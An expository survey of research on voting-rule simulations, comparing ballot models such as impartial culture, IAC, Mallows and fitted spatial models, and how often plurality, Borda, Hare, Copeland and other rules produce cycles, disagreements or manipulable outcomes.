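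Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, asked how often a random sample of voters has the same majority preferences as the population it comes from. Under IC, a sample with an odd number of voters never does, because the population ties on every pair and an odd sample can't. They also drew samples from real election surveys, including a 1976 West German survey in which the parties were so close that samples of 2,000 voters picked the survey's majority winner only about 81% of the time, roughly what a 51-to-49 contest would give. Yet almost none of those samples contained a cycle, so an electorate can be very evenly divided and still be far from IC.

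### Dispute rates in the limit

For any fixed distribution of ballots, the share of voters with each ranking approaches that ranking's probability as the electorate grows. Each rule therefore ends up electing whoever it would elect if the shares matched the probabilities exactly, unless that result is a tie. Without a tie, the dispute rate approaches 0% if the rules would elect the same candidate and 100% if they would elect different ones.

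Suppose each voter copies a ballot picked at random from the 55-voter election in the first section. In that election's closest contest, e beats d by 28 to 27. With a million voters, e's expected lead over d is about 18 standard deviations, and the other gaps that matter are even larger by this measure. The five rules will therefore almost always elect the same four winners as in the original election.

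IC avoids both extremes because all candidates tie under every rule in its underlying distribution. The 34.3% dispute rate for three candidates measures how often the five rules give different results from the same chance imbalances in the ballots.

IAC and the spatial models also have dispute rates between 0% and 100%, but for a different reason. Caizergues and colleagues cite a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which implies that a model with interchangeable voters is equivalent to drawing a population at random and then drawing independent voters from it. With three candidates and a million voters, the standard deviation of a head-to-head margin is about 378,000 votes under IAC, compared with 1,000 under IC, so few IAC contests are close to a tie. The 23.3% dispute rate under IAC is the share of populations on which the rules disagree.

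### Where IC produces the most cycles

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that IC is a worst case for cycles under three conditions:

- There are three candidates.
- The number of voters goes to infinity, with each voter drawing independently from the same distribution. Ballots may contain ties.
- The distribution's own majority preferences are transitive, counting a tied pair as a weak preference in both directions.

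The proof first shows that cycles disappear in large electorates unless every pair of candidates is tied in the distribution. Suppose a majority of the distribution prefers a to b. Transitivity then requires that a also beats c, or that c beats b, or both. If a beats c in the distribution, one of the two possible cycles requires c to beat a among the sampled voters, and the other requires b to beat a. The probability of either result tends to zero as the number of voters grows. If c beats b in the distribution, the same argument applies, except that the first cycle requires b to beat c.

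That leaves the distributions in which all three pairs are tied. When ballots have no ties, the correlation between a candidate's two margins is 1 − 2q, where q is the share of voters who rank that candidate in the middle. Every ballot has exactly one candidate in the middle, so the three values of q add up to 1, and so do the three correlations. The normal approximation used earlier for Condorcet winners then gives the probability of a cycle as

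1/4 − (arcsin ρ₁ + arcsin ρ₂ + arcsin ρ₃)/(2π), with ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ = 1.

The arcsine curve bends upwards for positive values, so the sum of the three arcsines is smallest when all three correlations equal 1/3. Only IC has both tied pairs and equal correlations, and the formula then gives an 8.8% probability of a cycle. Other distributions with tied pairs can have a much lower probability. For example, if a is always first or last, with all four such rankings equally likely, a's two margins are identical, so a either beats both rivals or loses to both, and a cycle is impossible.

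Ballots with ties lower the rate of cycles, except that voters who are indifferent among all three candidates have no effect on it. In 1995, Jones and colleagues reported that allowing ties reduced cycles from 8.8% to 5.6% of elections with 1,000,001 voters, and argued that more realistic ballots explained why real cycles are so rare. Tsetlin and colleagues point out that any other departure from impartial culture, realistic or not, would also have lowered the rate unless it built in a cycle. A drop in cycles is therefore weak evidence for any particular model of voters.

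The condition on the number of voters matters. Suppose each voter has the ranking a > b > c with probability 50.2%, and c > a > b or b > c > a with probability 24.9% each. On average, a easily beats b and b easily beats c, but a beats c by only 50.2% to 49.8%. With 1,001 voters, c beats a in about 45% of elections, and nearly all of these have a cycle. With a million voters, c beats a in fewer than one in 10,000 elections. So IC is not the worst case for an electorate of a given size, even among transitive distributions.

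The transitivity condition excludes distributions such as Sauermann's rotated lists, which contain a cycle before anyone draws a ballot.

If no pair is close, cycles are rare even when the electorate isn't very large. If every pair in a transitive distribution is at least 55 to 45, each contest among 951 voters produces the wrong winner at most about once in a thousand elections. With three candidates, a cycle then occurs in at most about 0.3% of elections.

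### More than three candidates

Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that IC also produces the most cycles with more than three candidates. They argue that a distribution needs ties on every pair to give every intransitive outcome a chance, and that the overall rate is probably highest when each set of three candidates cycles as often as possible. They add that a problem that treats all candidates alike should have a solution that does too, and IC is the only such distribution over rankings without ties. This last argument is the weakest, because a symmetric problem can have an asymmetric solution. Sauermann still described the claim as a conjecture in 2022.

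The three-candidate theorem does at least give an upper bound for four candidates. Four candidates form four triples, and each triple can cycle in at most 8.8% of large elections, so no distribution that meets the conditions can produce a cycle in more than 35.1% of them. IC produces one in only 26.0%, because two of its cycles often occur in the same election. The conjecture would fail with four candidates only if some other distribution that meets the conditions spread its cycles over more elections than IC does.

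Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns cycles, not disputes. Cycles played no part in the fall in Hare's Condorcet efficiency from 72% to 32% when candidates were bunched.

### A small group with identical ballots

The perturbed culture shows how little it takes to leave IC. Each voter submits one fixed ranking, a > b > c and so on, with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking from IC. Williamson and Sargent introduced the model in 1967 to study the Condorcet paradox. It returns in Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, and in Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*

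For any fixed θ above 0, all five rules elect a with probability approaching 1:

- Under plurality, a expects a share θ + (1−θ)/m of the first places, and each rival expects (1−θ)/m.
- Under Borda, the random ballots favour nobody on average, and each fixed ballot gives a at least one point more than any rival.
- In each head-to-head contest, a expects a share 1/2 + θ/2. In a large electorate a is therefore the Condorcet winner, whom Copeland and sequential pairwise voting always elect.
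- Under Hare, when k candidates remain, a expects a share θ + (1−θ)/k of the first places. That is above the average of 1/k, so a is never last.

With a million voters and θ at 1%, candidate a leads each rival head to head by an expected 10,000 votes, or ten standard deviations, so the dispute rate is practically zero. The dispute rate also vanishes in the Mallows model, where ballots are noisy copies of one ranking. Caizergues and colleagues call this limit trivial because the probability that the favoured candidate is the Condorcet winner approaches 1.

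How large θ has to be depends on the number of voters. Let θ = t/√n. Then a's expected margin over a rival is θn = t√n votes, with a standard deviation of about √n, so a wins with probability Φ(t) for any n. The leads in first places and Borda points also have means and standard deviations proportional to √n. In large electorates the dispute rate therefore depends on θ and n only through t. As n grows, the electorate behaves like IC if θ shrinks faster than 1/√n, and disputes disappear if θ shrinks more slowly.

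For three candidates, adding up the chances that a trails b or c head to head, in first places or in Borda points gives an upper limit on the dispute rate:

| t = θ√n | θ with 10,000 voters | θ with a million voters | Disputed elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.3% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% | at most 14.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% | at most 2.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.4% | at most 0.3% |

IC's dispute rate applies to a million voters only if any shared tendency among them amounts to much less than one voter in a thousand. For a committee of 25, the threshold is about one voter in five, so IC is a less extreme assumption.

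### Nurmi's test

Nurmi (1992), in *An Assessment of Voting System Simulations*, tested how robust results under IC are to one major and several minor changes to the model. Nurmi (2010), in *Applied Social Choice*, summarises the results for electorates in which 5% or 10% of voters have identical rankings and the rest follow IC. Condorcet efficiencies changed "quite significantly", and for some numbers of candidates and voters even the order of the rules changed. The rules also tended to disagree less than under pure IC.

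The perturbed culture can reverse the order of plurality and Borda. With five candidates, 901 voters and θ = 10%, a normal approximation puts plurality's Condorcet efficiency above 99% and Borda's at about 92%, whereas Merrill's figures for five candidates under IC were 60% and 85%. Each shared ballot puts a ahead of b by one vote under plurality but by only one point under Borda, where the random ballots can easily shift the difference between two candidates by several points. Candidate b therefore wins under Borda about 8% of the time. If the voters in the group agreed on a but ranked the others at random, b would lose this advantage, so neither this order nor Merrill's holds in general.

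By 2010, Nurmi was sharply critical of IC as a description of voters. Nurmi rejects its usual justification, that we should treat all rankings as equally likely because we know nothing about future preferences. Not knowing the probabilities, Nurmi argues, doesn't tell us that they are equal. IC would still be a convenient assumption if more plausible models gave similar results, but they often give very different ones.

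Nurmi considers IAC only slightly better. Both models generate each election independently of the previous one. If voters behaved that way, parties would have no core supporters and campaigns would be very different from real ones. Nurmi suggests modelling an initial profile and its changes from one ballot to the next as two separate mechanisms.

Nurmi nevertheless defends simulations as a way to identify what makes cycles or disagreements more or less likely. In this view, they are not forecasts, and the 8.8% figure means only that cycles would be that common if opinions resembled IC.

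That defence works for the number of candidates, because adding candidates reduces agreement between rules under most of the models considered so far. It works badly for the number of voters, which hardly mattered under IC in Chamberlin and Cohen's simulations but had a very large effect in the spatial model. IC can therefore be wrong about which variables are important, as well as about the percentages.

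### What IC is still good for

IC favours no candidate and has no parameters to adjust, so it is a convenient neutral baseline. Nurmi argues that agreement rates under IC give a "profile-neutral view" of how far apart two rules are, and reports that Borda is nearly as close to Copeland as MaxiMin is. This is informative because Borda, unlike MaxiMin, can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. But a measure that is neutral between candidates still depends on the model. Under IAC with three candidates, plurality is closer to Borda than antiplurality is, but this does not hold under IC.

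Near-ties also make IC a good way to find differences between rules. If two rules can disagree, thousands of close elections will probably include an example, while a model with a clear favourite may produce none. A rule that rarely misses a Condorcet winner under IC has passed a fairly hard test, though it can still fail an equally relevant one, as Hare does.

Under IC, voting rules sometimes all do so badly that the comparison cannot separate them. One example is coalitional manipulation, in which a group of voters misreports its rankings to get a winner they all prefer. Durand cites a 1996 result of Kim and Roush that, for many rules, the probability that such manipulation is possible approaches 1 under IC.

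The perturbed culture does separate the rules. Under plurality, the voters who prefer a given rival to a have an expected share of (1−θ)/2. If they all vote for that rival, it beats a, whose expected share is θ + (1−θ)/m, whenever θ is below (m−2)/(3m−2). With four candidates, this threshold is 20%. Durand finds a threshold of (m−3)/(5m−3), or about 6%, for a two-round runoff and zero for Hare. Even a very unrealistic model can therefore distinguish between rules better than IC does.

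The strongest reason to use IC is to check computer code, because so many exact values are known. Caizergues and colleagues' correction for odd and even electorates means that a test doesn't need an enormous number of voters. Their Python package, Actinvoting, does the calculations.

IC is also useful in proofs. If a random profile has some property with positive probability, then at least one profile has it, whether or not real voters would ever produce it. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) uses a random construction of this kind to improve the best known impossibility result for a type of winning committee.

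### A worst case with some noise

A researcher who distrusts every single ballot model can ask what happens under the worst of many. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, adapts a method that Spielman and Teng developed to explain why some algorithms run quickly in practice despite terrible worst cases. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of allowed ballot distributions. In one version, each distribution produces noisy copies of a different true ranking.
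2. Let an imaginary adversary assign one of these distributions to each voter, coordinating the choices in any way.
3. Have each voter draw a ballot independently from the assigned distribution.
4. Report the probability of the unwanted outcome under the assignment that makes it most likely.

The adversary can choose any underlying preferences for the voters but can't control the noise. The noise usually eliminates paradoxes that depend on a precise arrangement of ballots, leaving those that survive small changes.

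Xia proves that the probability of a majority cycle can behave in only two ways when the number of candidates is fixed and every allowed distribution gives every ranking at least some minimum probability. If no mixture of the allowed distributions contains a cycle, even after we break its tied pairs in whichever direction would help create one, the probability falls exponentially as voters are added, whatever the adversary does. If some mixture does contain such a cycle, the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed positive level for infinitely many electorate sizes.

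Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, gives an example with two allowed distributions over three candidates:

| | abc | acb | bca | cba | bac | cab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Second distribution | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

If every voter draws from the first distribution, a beats both rivals by 5 to 3 in expectation, and cycles disappear. If half the voters draw from each distribution, a ties with b and with c in expectation, while b beats c by 9 to 7. The electorate then has a cycle whenever a beats b and loses to c. By the normal approximation, that happens in about 17% of large elections, nearly twice the rate under IC. This is consistent with the result of Tsetlin and colleagues, whose transitivity condition excludes the mixture because c ties with a and a ties with b, yet b beats c.

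Suppose the method's allowed distributions are neutral, meaning that relabelling the candidates in one always produces another allowed distribution. The adversary can then assign all the relabelled versions of a distribution equally often, which makes the average uniform over rankings. Every contest is then an expected tie, as under IC, and cycles persist in large electorates. IC is unlikely to describe any electorate, but the adversary can always produce its ties as a worst case unless the model gives some candidates an advantage.

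Xia describes this as an asymptotic answer to the question Tsetlin and colleagues left open, since no distribution can give the probability of cycles a higher order of growth than IC does. This result is much weaker than their conjecture. It treats a cycle rate that stays at 8.8% the same as one that approaches 100%, because neither falls to zero. Researchers can use smoothed analysis to identify which problems will fade as the electorate grows, but they still need a simulation or an exact calculation to estimate how common the others are.

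The 2021 paper applies the method to individual rules. Plurality, Borda and Hare can keep failing to elect Condorcet winners however many voters there are. For a wide range of rules, the chance that a voter would do better by not voting shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Xia concludes that failing to elect Condorcet winners is the bigger concern. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) uses a slightly more restricted model and finds that a rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions with high probability. It leaves open whether the same is true for a slightly stronger version of Arrow's theorem.

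Xia's results on ties are more directly useful to people who write simulations. No rule can treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike and always name a single winner, because one ballot for a > b and one for b > a leave no fair way to choose. For scoring rules, breaking ties alphabetically or by one chosen voter's ballot can violate equal treatment with a probability of order 1/√n. Xia proposes setting aside every ranking that has the same number of voters as another ranking, and breaking ties with the most common one left. This lowers the order to at most n^(−m!/4), or n^(−3/2) for three candidates. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, the probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, ignoring constant factors. However, the method needs many more voters than possible rankings. With ten candidates and 100 IC voters, almost certainly no two ballots are the same,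 so each submitted ranking has one voter and the program needs another way to break the tie.

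## Testing rules under several ballot models at once

A simpler way to guard against a misleading ballot model is to run the same rules under several models and see which results change. This is becoming more common, but of the 130 papers with ranked ballots that Boehmer and colleagues reviewed, 16.2% still used only IC. After IC, the most common models were Mallows (28.5% of papers), spatial (20%), urn (15.3%) and single-peaked (9.2%).

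The same review sorts the sizes of the elections into six rough groups:

| Kind of election | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 2–30 | 2–30 |
| Institutions | 2–30 | 30–2,000 |
| Politics | 2–20 | 2,000 or more |
| A few judges ranking many options | at least as many as voters | up to 50 |
| Test elections for committee rules | 100–500 | 100–500 |
| Participatory budgeting | 4–200 | 200–100,000 |

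Papers often use small elections because the problem is hard to compute, and many don't mention an application. In the fourth row, where judges are looking for the best option, ballots should resemble noisy copies of a true ranking, which the Mallows model produces. Yet researchers rarely use that model there, and they use IC even more than elsewhere.

### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes a ballot less likely the further it is from that ranking. The distance κ is the number of candidate pairs that the ballot and the central ranking put in opposite orders. A ballot's probability is proportional to φ^κ, where the parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 every ballot equals the central ranking, and at φ = 1 the model is IC.

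Suppose the central ranking is a > b > c and φ is 0.5. The ranking abc has a probability of 38.1%, acb and bac have 19.0% each, bca and cab have 9.5% each, and cba has 4.8%. To draw a ballot, a program can insert the candidates one at a time in their central order. Each new candidate goes in last place with weight 1, one place higher with weight φ, two places higher with weight φ², and so on. In this example, b goes below a with probability 2/3, and c then goes last with probability 4/7, so the probability of abc is 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, or 38.1%.

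Keeping φ fixed while adding candidates makes the voters more alike. With φ = 0.5 and three candidates, a ballot differs from the central ranking on 0.9 candidate pairs on average, which is 60% of the IC average of 1.5. With ten candidates it differs on 7.3 pairs, only 32% of the IC average of 22.5. A study that held φ at 0.5 and raised m from three to ten would therefore change both the number of candidates and how similar the voters are. Boehmer and colleagues recommend a normalised parameter, norm-φ, which fixes the average number of differing pairs as a share of the IC average, m(m−1)/4.

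Under a Mallows model with one central ranking, disagreements between voting rules vanish as the number of voters grows. Some researchers instead mix two Mallows models with opposite central rankings. If the two models have equal weight and equal noise, every head-to-head contest is tied in expectation, as under IC.

### Ignoring names, and the map of elections

The impartial anonymous and neutral culture (IANC) puts two profiles in the same class if reordering the voters and renaming the candidates turns one into the other, whereas IAC allows only reordering the voters. Every IANC class is equally likely.

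With three voters and three candidates, there are 216 profiles, which form 56 lists of counts and ten classes. Nine classes contain six lists each, one for every way of renaming the candidates. The tenth, the majority cycle, contains only two lists, because renaming the candidates either leaves the cycle unchanged or reverses it. The probability of a cycle is therefore 10% under IANC, compared with 3.6% under IAC and 5.6% under IC.

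IANC and IAC soon become nearly identical as the number of voters grows. With 21 voters there are 10,966 classes, and all but four contain six lists. Classes can also shorten an exhaustive search, since plurality, Borda, Hare and Copeland treat all candidates alike, apart from tie-breaking. Comparing these rules for three voters requires checking ten profiles instead of 216. Sequential pairwise voting requires more profiles because its fixed order treats candidates differently.

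The map of elections also ignores names, and it shows how similar the profiles from different models are. *Map of Elections* describes the method:

1. Generate many profiles, usually with the same m and n, from different models.
2. For each pair of profiles, match the candidates and voters of one with those of the other so that the matched ballots differ on as few pairs of candidates as possible. The total number of differences is the distance between the profiles.
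3. Draw each profile as a point on a plane, so that the distances between points come as close as possible to the distances from step 2.

For example, the three-voter cycle is at distance 0 from its reverse. Its distance from a unanimous profile is 4, because one ballot can match exactly and the other two each differ on two pairs of candidates.

The map has reference points such as "identity", where all ballots are the same, "uniformity", where every ranking is equally common, and "antagonism", where two equal groups have opposite rankings. IC profiles lie near uniformity, and Mallows profiles form a path from identity to uniformity as φ rises. For realistic ballots of no particular type, Boehmer and colleagues suggest models that lie between identity, uniformity and the spatial models with two or more dimensions. Examples are the Mallows model, urns that add few copies, and a five-dimensional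 spatial model.

The exact distance takes so long to compute that their map uses only eight candidates and 96 voters. A faster version, the positionwise distance, compares only how often each candidate appears in each place. It can miss differences in the pairwise results, on which Copeland's rule depends. For example, suppose one profile has six voters, two each with the rankings abc, bca and cab, and another has six voters who each have a different ranking. In both profiles every candidate is first twice, second twice and last twice, so the positionwise distance is 0. But the first profile has a cycle of 4-to-2 victories, while every pair ties in the second.

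Even the exact distance does not predict the winner. In the 55-voter election, the Copeland winner changes when a single voter swaps d and e.

### Laslier's common-interest voters

Laslier ran plurality, Borda, Copeland and approval voting under four kinds of ballot model, mostly with 11 voters and three, five or fifteen candidates.

In the common-interest model, the candidates have a true order of quality and voters disagree only because they make mistakes. Each voter judges every pair separately and is more reliable when the two candidates are further apart in the true order. With the settings Laslier used for the main results, a voter is right 60% of the time about adjacent candidates, 71% about candidates two places apart and 87% about candidates four places apart. A voter's judgements can form a cycle, so plurality has no natural definition here.

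Approval voters in these simulations respond to a published ranking, at first Copeland's. They approve everyone they prefer to the leader, and they approve the leader too if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. The table gives the average true rank of the winner, where 1 is perfect:

| | n=5, m=5 | n=11, m=5 | n=11, m=15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Approval, first response | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.41 |

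Laslier reports an average rank of 1.73 for Copeland with 11 voters and five candidates, which can't be right. The model's probabilities imply that a Condorcet winner exists in 87.6% of these elections, and they also determine how often each candidate is that winner. To reach 1.73, Copeland's winner in the remaining elections would need an average rank of 5.3, but there are only five candidates. The program may have added up the ranks of tied winners. Even if the best candidate won every election without a Condorcet winner, Copeland's average would be 1.20, so Borda would still do better than Copeland.

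The hardest comparison is between the best candidate and the second best. Eleven voters get it wrong about a quarter of the time, and when they do, the best candidate can't be the Condorcet winner. Borda does better because it also counts how both candidates do against the rest, where the voters' judgements are more reliable.

Borda's advantage depends on sincere voting. When all voters responded to the Borda ranking by pushing strong rivals down their ballots, the winner's average rank with 15 candidates was 14.4. With four candidates, for example, voters who correctly prefer 1 to 2 submit 1 > 4 > 3 > 2, and those who mistakenly prefer 2 submit 2 > 4 > 3 > 1. Everyone gives candidate 4, the worst, two points, so it wins whenever between one third and two thirds of the voters are mistaken. The same strategy caused large changes of winner with 15 candidates under IC and in the spatial models,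 so the danger isn't limited to voters with common interests.

### Dividing a cake

In the distributive models, each candidate proposes a way to divide a cake among the voters, who rank the proposals by the size of their own slice. In the "consensual" version, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each voter's slice, then divides by the total so that the slices add up to one cake. In the "inegalitarian" version, each proposal has a randomly chosen degree of inequality, and the program assigns the slices to voters at random. Laslier found a Condorcet winner in these percentages of elections:

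| Model | m=3, n=3 | m=3, n=99 | m=5, n=3 | m=5, n=99 | m=15, n=3 | m=15, n=99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 94.7 | 91.4 | 84.0 | 75.5 | 59.1 | 41 |
| Consensual | 75.1 | 76.1 | 37.9 | 39 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inegalitarian | 80.3 | 94.1 | 41.9 | 81 | 1.3 | 21 |

(The whole numbers appear to come from only 100 elections each, so they could easily be off by several points.)

The consensual figures are close to the 75%, 31% and 0.1% that coin tosses would give. Without the division by the total, these would be IC ballots, and a candidate with an unusually large total would tend to beat everyone. The division cancels that advantage and, in a large electorate, leaves the head-to-head margins uncorrelated, so a candidate who beats one rival is no more likely to beat another. This is consistent with the theorem that IC maximises cycles, because the theorem assumes independent voters and here a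 larger slice for one voter means less for the others.

In the inegalitarian version, adding voters makes a Condorcet winner much more likely. A very unequal proposal gives most people a small share, so a majority tends to prefer the more equal of two proposals. In a large electorate, about 62% of voters prefer the most equal proposal in the model to the most unequal one.

Plurality favours unequal divisions, because a candidate collects first places by giving a few voters very large slices. Laslier measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. With 11 voters and 15 candidates, the average index was 0.54 for plurality's winner, 0.42 for a candidate picked at random, and 0.26 for both Borda's and Copeland's winners.

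### More candidates, less agreement

Laslier's impartial and spatial results show how agreement changes with the number of candidates. One spatial model places everyone on a line and the other in a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. These are agreement rates in percent, with 11 voters:

| Pair | Model | m=3 | m=5 | m=15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda–Copeland | IC | 88.9 | 78.0 | 69.6 |
| Borda–Copeland | Line | 86.8 | 77.7 | 61.6 |
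| Borda–Copeland | Rectangle | 87.4 | – | 62.4 |
| Plurality–Copeland | Line | 73.6 | 52.8 | 30.5 |
| Plurality–Copeland | Rectangle | 78.2 | 53.8 | 23.3 |
| Plurality–Borda | IC | 80.0 | 58.6 | 24.8 |

(The original gives 53.8 for the missing entry, which is the same as plurality's and probably a copying error.) Agreement falls in every row, most of all for plurality. With three or five candidates, Borda and Copeland agree about equally often under IC and on the line, even though cycles occur under IC and not on the line.

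The effect of the number of voters depends on the ballot model. With 50 candidates under IC, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner fell from 41% with three voters to 20% with eleven. In a four-dimensional spatial model with 50 candidates, the share rose from 46% with five voters to 91% with 99.

### Fifty-four rules and six sources of ballots

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules on three-candidate elections from six sources. Four were mathematical models: IC, IAC, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions, each with 99 voters and 30,000 elections. The other two were a German survey and an American survey in which people rated politicians. Every set of three politicians in a survey was treated as an election among the respondents who had rated all three, which gave 126,637 German elections and 847 American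 ones.

Each rule received two scores, one for resistance to strategy and one for efficiency. Resistance to strategy is the share of elections in which no group of voters could gain by misreporting its rankings. Efficiency is the share in which sincere voting elects the candidate with the highest total satisfaction, as measured by the survey ratings or the model's utilities.

Suppose four voters have c > a > b, three have a > b > c and two have b > a > c. Plurality elects c, but the last two voters could elect a by voting for a, so plurality fails the resistance test here. Hare elects a and passes the test, because neither c's supporters nor b's can change the result to their advantage.

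The German survey gave these scores, in percent:

| Rule | Resistance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 77.5 | 90.3 |
| Borda | 62.3 | 95.4 |
| Hare | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise Hare | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| MaxiMin | 84.6 | 95.2 |
| Highest total rating | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| First choice on a randomly drawn ballot | 100.0 | 51.8 |

Copeland and sequential pairwise voting were not among the 54 rules. Their efficiency would be close to 95.2%, like that of the other rules that elect Condorcet winners, because cycles were rare. Their resistance can't be inferred this way, because resistance ranged from 71% to 98% among those other rules.

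The large German sample makes the figures look more precise than they are. Green-Armytage and colleagues calculate confidence intervals as if the elections were independent, but a survey with 21 politicians supplies 1,330 elections from overlapping sets of respondents and candidates.

Under all six sources, the most efficient scoring rule was somewhere between plurality and antiplurality. Adding a provision to elect the Condorcet winner, if there is one, also never lowered a rule's resistance under any of the sources.

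For most rules, the second finding is a theorem that holds under any ballot model. It applies whenever a majority that knows the other ballots can always elect the candidate it wants, as it can under plurality, Borda and Hare. Suppose such a rule elects a and nobody can usefully manipulate it. Then no majority prefers another candidate b to a, because that majority could have elected b. Voters who prefer b to a already rank b above a, so they can't make b the Condorcet winner by changing their ballots. The new provision therefore gives them no new way to elect b.

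The order of the rules was less stable. Apart from the random ballot, Hare and its Condorcet version were the most resistant rules under four sources: the two surveys, IAC and the eight-dimensional model. On the line, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner and otherwise uses antiplurality was more resistant. Under IC, where many rules are almost always open to manipulation, the resistance scores correlated at only 0.57 to 0.62 with those from the same four sources. The abstract's description of the results as "highly robust" across sources is therefore too generous. With nine voters instead of 99, the IC scores were closer to those from the other sources.

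### A spatial model fitted to observed ballots

Plassmann and Tideman (2013), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, object to choosing a ballot model for its mathematical convenience. They point out that even Gehrlein, who did many of the exact calculations, wrote that none of the studies he cited had claimed that IC or IAC describes reality in any particular situation. They think results from such models give only upper limits on how often paradoxes happen. Exact calculations are also cumbersome, and none existed at the time for more than three candidates, though Bruns and Ichim have since supplied some.

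Their alternative is a spatial model fitted to observed elections. Three candidates define a plane, and voters are spread around a central point in a circular bell curve. The lines halfway between each pair of candidates cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking, and the share of the bell curve above a wedge is the probability of that ranking. The program uses distributions fitted to real data to draw the wedge angles and the distance from the voters' centre to the point where the lines meet.

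Simulated elections with independent voters would have been too uniform, so Plassmann and Tideman added variation. Each ranking's share of an electorate of a million now varies between elections as much as it would with 331 independent voters.

They simulated a million elections for each of 16 electorate sizes. These are percentages of all elections:

| Voters | Plurality misses a Condorcet winner | Borda does | Hare does | Copeland ties |
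|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.87 | 6.17 | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| 101 | 6.42 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1,001 | 4.74 | 2.74 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,001 | 4.48 | 2.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Copeland's ties here are exactly the elections without a Condorcet winner, so we can use the bottom row to bound how often our five rules disagree. They disagree in at least 4.6% of elections, which is the total of plurality's misses and the ties. The most it could be is 7.1%, if Borda's misses all fall on other elections. For large electorates, the exact rates of disagreement were 34.3% under IC and 23.3% under IAC.

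Whether the number of voters is odd or even matters here too. Copeland has a tie or at least one of the paradoxes in 24.6% of elections with 10 voters, compared with 2.8% with 11. The difference vanishes with a million voters.

Hare misses the fewest Condorcet winners here and plurality misses the most. The order is the same for three candidates under IC and in the rerun of Merrill's study at a dispersion of 1.0, but not when the candidates were bunched together. The fitted model supports the more favourable view of Hare only to the extent that future elections resemble those used to fit it, and Plassmann and Tideman had no fitted parameters for four or more candidates.

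### How many voters are enough

For electorates of a thousand or more, the choice of model usually matters far more than the exact number of voters. McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 three-candidate elections with 4,001 voters for each of their spatial models. The results were "essentially unchanged" with 1,001 and 3,001 voters. Chance moves a candidate's vote share by about 1.6 percentage points with 1,001 voters and 0.8 with 4,001, much less than the candidates' positions do. The finding doesn't extend to small committees, as plurality's 9.87% with 11 voters shows.

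The simulations measured how often Hare elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score. In some models the voters and candidates formed one bell curve, and in others they formed two camps. In a second set of simulations, each voter had a 35% chance of listing only one candidate, and unlisted candidates shared the remaining Borda points equally.

| Ballot model | Complete ballots | Some short ballots |
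|---|---|---|
| One bell curve on a line | 1.74% | 1.0% |
| Two equal camps on a line | 8.86% | 2.3% |
| Camps of 60% and 40% on a line | 1.68% | 1.7% |
| One bell curve in two dimensions | 0.33% | 0.2% |
| Equal camps on both of two dimensions | 12.08% | 0.3% |
| IC | 2.81% | – |
| IAC | 1.78% | – |

Equal camps produce this failure up to four times as often as IC does, so IC is not an upper limit. Equal camps are a special case, though, and changing the split on the line to 60–40 removes most of the effect. In the two-dimensional model with equal camps, short ballots nearly eliminate the failure, but they raise the share of elections in which Hare elects the candidate with the lowest total utility from 2.7% to 21.2%.

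## What real ballots show

Estimates of how often the choice of rule matters vary widely between ballot models. With three candidates and a large electorate, the five rules choose different winners in 34.3% of elections under IC, but in at most 7.1% under Plassmann and Tideman's fitted model. Recorded preferences are an imperfect check on these estimates because some collections contain few real votes, and those with real votes include many ballots that name only one candidate.

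### Political and union elections

Calia and colleagues, at Temple University, ran several rules on 625 sets of ballots. These came from 452 single-seat political elections, 69 elections in trade unions and similar organisations, 27 multi-seat elections and 77 votes for baseball awards. The single-seat results, in percent, were:

| | Political | Union |
|---|---|---|
| There is a Condorcet winner | 99.6 | 95.7 |
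| Hare elects that candidate | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Borda does | 95.6 | 89.4 |
| Plurality does | 92.7 | 81.8 |
| Borda–plurality agreement | 91.4 | 76.8 |
| Borda–Hare | 95.1 | 84.1 |
| Plurality–Hare | 93.1 | 79.7 |
| All methods agree, including Baldwin | 88.1 | 68 |

(The 68% follows from the 85.4% they report for both groups together.)

Agreement is much higher here than on random ballots, where Borda and plurality agreed in 54.1% of Calia and Sivek's large uniform elections. The difference between the two columns is also probably real, since it is nearly three standard errors for Borda and plurality. Calia and colleagues suspect the political collection has more one-sided contests. One is Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, where Joe Biden's last remaining rival withdrew before voting ended.

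Close elections produce most of the disagreements. Calia and colleagues measured closeness by the gap between the two highest Borda scores. Hare and Baldwin disagreed in 25 of 430 elections, and nearly all of those 25 were among the closest. In all 25, the runner-up had at least half of the leader's Borda score. They plotted these results and didn't give a dispute rate for each margin, but the overall rate of 14.6% must understate how often the choice of rule changes the winner in a competitive race.

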